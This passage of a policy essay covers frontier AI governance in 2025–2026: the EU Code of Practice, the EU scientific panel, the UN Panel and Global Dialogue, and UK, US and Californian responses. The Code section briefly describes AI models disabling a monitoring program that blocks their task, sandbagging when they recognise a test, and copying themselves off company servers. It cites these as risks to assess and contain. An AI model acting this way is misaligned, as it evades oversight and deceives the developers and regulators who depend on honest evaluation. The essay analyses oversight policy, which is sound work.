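The Code defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, because it does not require that humans have no clear path to regaining control. If an agent ignored an order to stop but engineers shut it down an hour later, the incident would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. The weakness that caused it could still count under the Code if it threatened large-scale harm. The broader definition covers failures that developers can already observe and test for.

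The Code requires every signatory to identify loss of control as a risk, whatever its model. The signatory must also write scenarios of how it might happen. For a coding agent, one scenario might be that the model disables a monitoring program because the program blocks its task.

**Analysis.** The company then gathers evidence, starting with information that does not depend on its own model. A synthesis report would be most useful at this stage, though the Code lists literature reviews as only one possible method, alongside forecasts, expert interviews and incident databases. The company then tests the model's capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do). Both matter for loss of control, because a model that can evade oversight is more dangerous if it is also inclined to do so.

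Because a model may recognise a test and behave differently, testers must use methods that reduce the risk of deception, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They may also use "model organisms", models trained to show a harmful tendency so that researchers can study it. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed the process, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

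The company uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may give a probability, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

**Acceptance.** For each of the four risks, the company defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go on to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The drafters did not say where the tiers should lie. For example, they set no limit on how long an agent may work unsupervised or how much AI research it may carry out by itself. Each company sets its own tiers and has to justify them to the AI Office.

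**Mitigation.** Safeguards must suit the risk and withstand attempts to get round them. The Code suggests, but does not require, measures such as removing training data that could teach a model to give a false account of its reasoning, or releasing the model first to a small group of vetted users. The security rules treat the model itself, like an employee, as a possible insider threat. The company must reduce the risk that the model copies itself off the company's servers. The standard method is to run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other computers. A company that chooses another method must achieve the same protection.

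The company documents all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the market. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions it would no longer do so. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour as well as its scores. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months. It must update the report sooner if something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident, and must report the incident itself within fixed deadlines.

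The process turns an uncertain finding into firm duties. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, as they define it, yet signatories must examine the risk for each new model. Samwald and colleagues justify this requirement with the precautionary principle, which they apply to risks that no one can fully assess from existing data. The drafters took the reasons for concern and some of the tests from the science, but they decided themselves to act before the evidence was complete.

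### The EU scientific panel

The EU scientific panel can respond to a surprising discovery about one model, unlike a code, which applies to all its signatories alike. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and a Commission implementing regulation of March 2025 contains the details. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules are stricter than the UN Panel's, which allow company employees to be members.

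The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border supervision. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. Its members can send one to the AI Office if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They can also send one if they suspect that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules, even if its developer used less than 10^25 operations to train it, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. They must set out the facts and their reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the provider or evaluate the model, but it does not have to.

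An alert requires only a reasoned suspicion about one model, whereas a synthesis report summarises findings about the whole field. Alerts therefore partly address the evidence dilemma, because officials can start collecting evidence before anyone has proved that a danger exists.

The mechanism did not work as planned in its first year. In July 2025, the Commission intended to rely on alerts until it gained its full powers in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it had opened the call for experts only that June, and it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of the twelve months before August 2026.

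No qualified alert is publicly known so far. The European Commission mentions none in its account of the panel, which it updated on 5 November 2026. It mentions a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and AI systems that improve themselves. Panel members sign a confidentiality declaration, so they may have sent an alert that has not been made public.

Panel members Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard all helped to lead the drafting of the Code. Two other members worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Maksym Andriushchenko as a chapter lead and Charlotte Stix as a writer. Their experience is useful to the AI Office, which has few specialists. But some of the same people summarised the evidence, translated it into measures and now advise on enforcement. If they overrate one danger or overlook another, the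 later steps are less likely to correct the mistake.

### Industry influence and the case for flexible rules

Some critics feared that the Code would lose its substance because it was written in consultation with the companies it regulates. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, complained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had left bias, discrimination and privacy off the list of selected risks, although the Act mentions them. In a letter to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, Benifei (2025) and other negotiators of the AI Act argued that a model's capabilities determine whether it falls under the strict rules, but that its provider must then deal with all the systemic risks it actually creates. They urged her to reject the Code if it remained too weak.

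The final text only partly meets these objections. Signatories must consider discrimination and privacy when they list possible risks, but they can conclude that neither is a systemic risk of their model, which they cannot do for loss of control. Brando Benifei nevertheless welcomed the finished Code, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

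The drafters did not always remove what companies disliked. In its paper *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, objected to the four selected risks. It considered cyber offence by far the most concrete and warned that the list would shut out smaller developers and researchers. The drafters kept all four and gave loss of control a longer definition than before.

The companies' freedom to set their own risk tiers is a better example of possible dilution. Two developers could test equally capable models, set different risk limits and both decide to release. Industry pressure may have contributed to this freedom, but the state of the science would also explain it, since there was no established scientific threshold to weaken. In the first draft, Oliver and colleagues asked whether any standard or consensus on such tiers was forming.

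Defenders of the Code can reply that technical detail in a statute would become outdated too quickly. The history of the AI Act, from the gap in the 2021 proposal to the postponed deadlines of 2026, supports them. The drafters of the Code revised their list of risks within eight months. Companies must also keep their own safety frameworks up to date, normally reviewing them at least once a year, so practice can change without amending the Code. But changing the Code itself is harder than it looks, because under the third draft signatories keep the right to decide whether to sign an update.

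This reply is convincing for test methods, which may be obsolete within a year, but much weaker for questions of authority. Two such questions are whether an outside evaluator must examine every new frontier model and whether a company may judge for itself how much risk is acceptable. The answers do not depend on the latest research, so Parliament and the member states could have settled both in the Act without tying anyone to an outdated test.

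Much now depends on the thresholds in each company's framework. The AI Office sees the full frameworks, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside scientists will therefore often be unable to check how a company has applied their findings.

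## How the UN turns scientific findings into negotiation

The UN sends scientific evidence to governments and gives them a forum to discuss it. It cannot turn a finding into a duty for a developer, because it has nothing like the AI Act or the Code of Practice. On 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said at the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the UN Panel's preliminary report was going to every government that morning, and that what they did with it was "now up to all of us". No government has to reply to the report or give reasons for ignoring it.

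### The Panel and the Dialogue

The idea of pairing a scientific body with a political one came from an advisory group that Guterres set up in October 2023. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the group recommended both bodies in September 2024, and member states accepted them in the Global Digital Compact the same month. Resolution 79/325 then created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

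The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly designed the Dialogue as a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York, where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The subjects include safe systems, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments do not have to approve the summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

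Negotiation in the strict sense begins only in the second year. The Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These understandings will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution does not specify what happens if some states refuse to agree. Even if all states agreed, they would still have to negotiate a framework or treaty and then put it into their own laws before the understandings became rules.

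The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The resolution convenes it annually without an end date, but names venues only for 2026 and 2027. It also sets a three-year term for the Panel's current members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of policy specialists where participants described the mandates differently, saying that the Panel had a three-year remit but the Dialogue could convene only once more. The General Assembly may reconsider both bodies during the review.

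### The dispute over the Panel's design

In the 2025 negotiations, developing countries wanted a link between governments and the Panel, and the Global North opposed one. Both sides could cite the IPCC, where a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that governments tend to accept institutions that respond to their priorities, and may find a wholly isolated panel irrelevant. But too much government involvement can damage the scientists' credibility.

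The developing countries had a practical reason for their position, since a government with few AI researchers of its own has few other ways to get its questions studied. However, any channel open to Kenya or Uruguay would also have been open to the United States and China, which have far more officials to use it. The final text offers only a weak substitute, the co-chairs' briefings to the General Assembly.

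Governments agreed more easily to limit the role of the UN's own agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN bodies with digital mandates compete for shrinking donations and sometimes lobby governments to enlarge their roles. The negotiators therefore limited the UN to administrative and logistical support. They did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, so they drew on staff from several agencies. They could not agree on detailed working principles and adopted a vague resolution because it was politically easier.

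No state asked for a vote on that resolution in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

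The American representative objected on grounds of national sovereignty and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

This objection is hard to defend as a description of the Panel, whose members are not allowed to prescribe policy, let alone regulate anyone. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, since agreed facts make it easier for other states to demand common rules.

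Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because, its representative said, the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour and urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. China asked them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue".

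### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries (the UN has 193 members), according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before.

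The United Nations (2026) divided the programme into four parts: the benefits and wider effects of AI, the gaps between countries with and without it, the safety of AI systems, and human rights.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments do not expect to regulate a frontier developer soon, but they do expect to need computers, engineers and models that work in their languages.

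In his speech, Guterres listed safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue to non-military uses. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, advocated adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

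Civil society groups wanted firmer language than any of these speakers did. Five coalitions asked the Co-Chairs to put red lines in their summary, including bans on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

The text that came out of the meeting was the Co-Chairs' Summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

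1. AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to convene.

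The first of these most clearly reflects the Panel's report, which also distinguished access to AI from the capacity to shape it. The protection of children is another subject the report covered at length. The report gave developing countries evidence for their position on capacity-building, but it may not have changed anyone's mind. They had pressed for capacity-building well before the Panel existed, and the Assembly included it among the Dialogue's subjects in 2025.

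The Panel's findings on loss of control had less effect. None of the four areas mentions loss of control, biological weapons or the testing of models before release. Safety had its own session, and some of the specialists whose views Tanner and colleagues collected thought the report had helped to move the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building towards safety and security. Others found the debate abstract. The resulting list of areas in which views may be converging is modest compared with what Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Co-Chairs, had hoped for. IT-Online quotes him as hoping that Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

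The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the new Co-Chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea. They will have to lead the consultations on common understandings while the United States probably still opposes any global regulatory scheme.

### Four initiatives in the autumn of 2026

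Political leaders, company executives, scientists and Guterres all called for international rules between September and November 2026, before the second Dialogue. None of their proposals is binding yet, and they differ in whom they would bind and how.

| Initiative | Who would be bound | By what |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | Frontier developers and the states that join an institution | Mandatory tests before release; common standards and verification |
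| Proposals to the Security Council, 23 September | States that sign narrow agreements | For example, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | Organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks | Containment standards and incident reporting |
| Guterres's call in Barbados, 23 November | States, and developers through national rules | A shared framework that each state adapts |

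The Finnish-Norwegian statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories when it was published. Twenty-one came from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the other was Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. Some press accounts wrongly reported that 22 states had signed. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

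The leaders cautiously ask UN members to "explore" a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. They do not say what the thresholds would be or who would make the tests mandatory in the meantime. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted, so the comparison works only if states give similar consent, which is the hardest thing to get.

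The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally preferred an agency within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it was under the UN. Støre looked to the G7 and G20, which he considered more focused than the UN (DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). The two sponsors were therefore unsure that the UN was the best place for their plan, even though it was for UN members.

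The Security Council is the one UN body that can make decisions binding on all member states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. It discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. On 23 September 2026, at a meeting convened by France, it heard briefings, which create no obligations, from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Bengio.

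Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed "narrow" agreements that every state could support, together with common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Bengio told the Security Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, saying the race was "the product of choices" they had made (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

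The American position had changed little since February. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that bodies like it should share best practices to build national capacity, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Britain and France also argued for public control of AI, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), though neither had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call two days earlier.

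Kratsios has a point about expertise, which most governments lack. But his argument supports an international technical body at least as well as it supports leaving each country to govern AI on its own, because small states cannot all build their own testing institutes.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, with the registry eventually made public. They also wanted developers to initially keep frontier models "air-gapped", meaning physically cut off from outside networks. They said voluntary commitments are not enough (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). A few days earlier, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen had said that the AI Act was sufficient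 for the risks from rogue systems.

Bengio's signature is slightly awkward for the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that he and the Panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because these would politicise the Panel's work. Resolution 79/325 does not forbid him to campaign as an individual, and many governments will see no problem. But a government that already distrusts the Panel can now point out that a co-chair has publicly asked for a particular kind of regulator.

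At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, held by the UN and Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that need it. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted national approaches that can work together rather than a single approach for every country.

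His statements differ on the timetable. He asked states to draw up the framework within the next year, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. But he told reporters only that they should "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Starting discussions is much easier than drawing up a framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue either goal.

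The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm financial pledges. Guterres hopes for about three billion dollars in initial commitments to a fund for AI capacity-building, but the declaration names no donor. The safety plan needs funding because many states could not otherwise apply common tests or respond to an incident. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures presented by the UN's technology envoy and quoted by Mediafax.

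### Labour, inequality and the security framing

A former chief of staff of the OECD argues in IPS Journal that the more the UN discusses AI as a security threat, the less time it may give to harms that are already common. According to the article, the Security Council's briefers included no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South, and Bengio was the only one from outside the industry. The briefing did not cover the social and labour consequences of AI. The former official adds that algorithmic discrimination, unequal access to capital and computing power, and online violence against women deserve as much attention as loss of control.

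The criticism is fair about the guest list and labour but less fair about power. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue spoke at length about the gap between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and Altman also warned of power in too few hands. The Council's mandate for peace and security also explains part of the omission, and several members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

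The Dialogue has the opposite bias. Much of its summary covers divides and capacity, and it hardly mentions the specific dangers of frontier models. The UN therefore discusses both subjects, but inequality is handled in the Dialogue, which has no power beyond discussion, while frontier risk has reached the Council, which could in principle bind states but has not done so. The IPS Journal article proposes that if governments create an agency, its evaluations should include AI's effects on people, so that one body would deal with both kinds of harm.

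### Universal membership and the power to refuse

Most of the UN's work on AI rests on the assumption that rules are legitimate when every state has helped make them. Guterres argued in Barbados that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented (Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the case more concretely, saying that small states often have no say over rules that affect them, even though an AI agent could attack a bank in Bridgetown as easily as one in New York.

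An obvious objection is that the few states with most of the frontier developers can decline to take part. The United States lost the February vote by 117 to 2, and its policy did not change. Three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is on American territory, so an agency that the United States refused to join could not inspect most of what it was created to inspect.

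China's position is more ambiguous. It voted for the Panel and speaks in favour of cooperation at the UN, but its leaders have not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. It is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with supply chains for chips and AI. Its newest partners include Costa Rica, which helped to steer resolution 79/325 through the Assembly, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. Even governments that support the UN evidently do not regard it as the only legitimate place to deal with AI.

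States without developers still have customers, which partly answers the objection. President Macron said in a video message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Mottley wanted a similar condition in contracts, so that in an emergency her government could switch off a model it had bought. The EU already sets conditions for market access, and companies have to meet them whether or not their home governments approve.

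Barbados could not secure the tests and the emergency switch on its own, because a developer would lose little by leaving so small a market. A developer would lose much more by refusing the same demands from a hundred countries, which is probably the best practical argument for including every state. Those countries would also have to reject a model that failed the tests, even though their governments currently rank getting more AI capacity above safety.

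## How national governments use, adapt or bypass the reports

The UN has to leave it to governments to act on the science, and their responses have differed widely. Australia's industry department hosts the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues on its website, with a short summary that sits alongside the name of the country's adviser, Liming Zhu. California's experts used the report as the starting point for their own, and the state legislature then passed a law based partly on their work. The US federal government declined to sign the 2026 edition and relies on its own tests.

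These responses can be compared by asking whether each government helped to write the report, cites it in official texts, turned any of its findings into rules, or relies on its own scientists instead.

The third question is the hardest to answer, because a law can resemble a report without drawing on it. Report writers and legislators often use the same older sources, such as the safety policies that developers publish. The best evidence of influence is a citation or a statement by the people who drafted the law. Dates can sometimes rule influence out. The UN Panel's first report came out only in July 2026, after most of the national rules discussed here, so the question mainly concerns the International AI Safety Report.

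### United Kingdom

Britain did more than any other government to create the International AI Safety Report. It hosted the Bletchley summit, and its AI Security Institute still provides part of the report's secretariat. Yet Britain has no law on frontier models, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 doesn't list a bill to introduce one.

British ministers have avoided committing to an AI bill. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a timetable for one because the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A month later he gave a more substantial reason, saying that Britain believes the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, while the AI Security Institute studies the critical security risks of frontier models (Parallel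 Parliament). In July a minister told the House of Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" and again pointed to the institute (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Britain's reliance on sector regulators limits how it can act on the report it hosts, because a regulator of banks or hospitals has no authority over a developer that has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold it.

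On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. It based its case on the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The 2026 edition of the international report would support that case only partly, because it leaves out bias and privacy.

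Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further and introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The government refused to back the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The government also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency. Mondaq notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to pressure ministers.

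The UK government pays much closer attention to its own AI Security Institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* differs from a synthesis report because it summarises two years of the institute's own tests on frontier models. In the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the institute's report put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of government thinking.

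In November 2026 the institute's leaders wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham made the warning public before a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

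The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the institute drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. It cited Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models did most of the work in 26 percent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The institute acknowledged that many of the statistics were the developers' own estimates, so Britain still relied on the companies even when it used a national scientific body. But the national process was much quicker than the international one. The institute could use figures from August and September, whereas Bengio and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence before December 2025.

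Burnham responded mainly with diplomacy and funding. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

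To justify this change of emphasis, 10 Downing Street cites the government's own institute and Prime Minister Burnham's conversations with company leaders. It mentions neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel. The reports may have had some indirect influence, since institute staff help to produce one of them.

The one bill in his announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centres. It places duties on organisations that an AI system might attack, but not on the system's developer. In October, after Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had similarly complained that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's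 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The AI Security Institute is drafting standards for monitoring models and for openness about automated research, but companies will be free to ignore them.

### United States: the federal government

The US federal government declined to sign the 2026 edition of one of the two reports and voted against appointing the panel that writes the other.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed international bodies that create AI governance frameworks, and the White House fears that adversaries such as Russia and China could shape global standards. In June 2026 a State Department official repeated the opposition to global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The phrase gives priority to harms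 that have already happened, while the International AI Safety Report deals largely with risks for which evidence is still incomplete.

The administration has also changed the language of its own scientific bodies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them (German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*). By October 2026, CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government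 now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

American officials still study several of the dangers that Bengio and colleagues describe, although NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May 2026. NIST also shifted the focus of the consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, to the science of measurement. Its six new task groups include one on risks and impacts, one on the bias and limitations of generative tools, and one on chemical and biological security (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). Officials did not need the report for this work, because the federal government began it in 2023 and 2024, before the first full edition.

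It is harder to judge how much science the government gets from these bodies. CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). According to FedScoop, NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The move could help their findings reach decision-makers faster, but outsiders may find it harder to tell a technical judgement from a political one.

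Federal findings also rarely become legal obligations. The US government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements, such as agreements by Microsoft, Google and xAI to submit models for testing (The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*) and an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. According to the University of Turku, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 discourages Congress from creating a new federal AI regulator.

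The US administration is more willing to discuss AI risk with China than with the UN as a whole. After President Xi's visit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, compared the channel to the Cold War "red phone" between Washington and Moscow (Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). Such a channel lets two governments exchange their own information without first accepting anyone else's assessment.

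### California

California is the clearest documented case of the International AI Safety Report influencing a law, although the influence came in two stages and much of the law's content did not come from the report.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by Senator Scott Wiener. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the later bill, Newsom said he would not settle for a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three academics to study how the state should approach generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

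In the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say they "build directly upon" the first edition of the international report. They take most of their description of current AI capabilities from it, along with its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), and quote its account of the evidence dilemma at length.

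The two reports also involved some of the same people. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, also worked on the international report and the EU's Code of Practice, and Yoshua Bengio reviewed the California draft.

The Californian experts then went further than their source, which makes no policy recommendations. They do not support or oppose any particular bill, but they propose principles for legislation, which they sum up as "trust but verify". To reach these principles, they had to decide what counts as evidence, and they argue that policymakers may use theory, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. For example, they write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

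Historical cases explain why Bommasani and colleagues put so much weight on disclosure. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left consumers less able to choose and undermined stronger state laws. Energy companies knew about the risks of climate change from their internal research. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they do not accuse AI developers of similar motives, but they argue that legislators should not depend entirely on an industry's account of its own product.

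A sceptic could object that such comparisons are easy to cherry-pick. Tobacco was already known to harm people when companies disputed the evidence, whereas some of the most serious AI risks may never materialise. The experts partly answer this by advising legislators to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. They also include cases such as seat belts and building codes, where regulation helped build public trust without stopping innovation.

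The experts also write that between the March 2025 draft and the final version, evidence grew that AI models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of the models. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from the companies, which fits the experts' argument for outside verification.

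They recommend responding to the evidence dilemma with laws that produce evidence. These laws would require public disclosure, protect whistleblowers, give outside researchers access, and create a system for reporting harmful events. A legislature can adopt such measures before it knows how large a risk is, and the information it receives may show whether stricter rules are necessary. The measures cost developers less than a licensing system would, so a mistaken law does less damage. But they offer limited protection if the first serious incident is a disaster.

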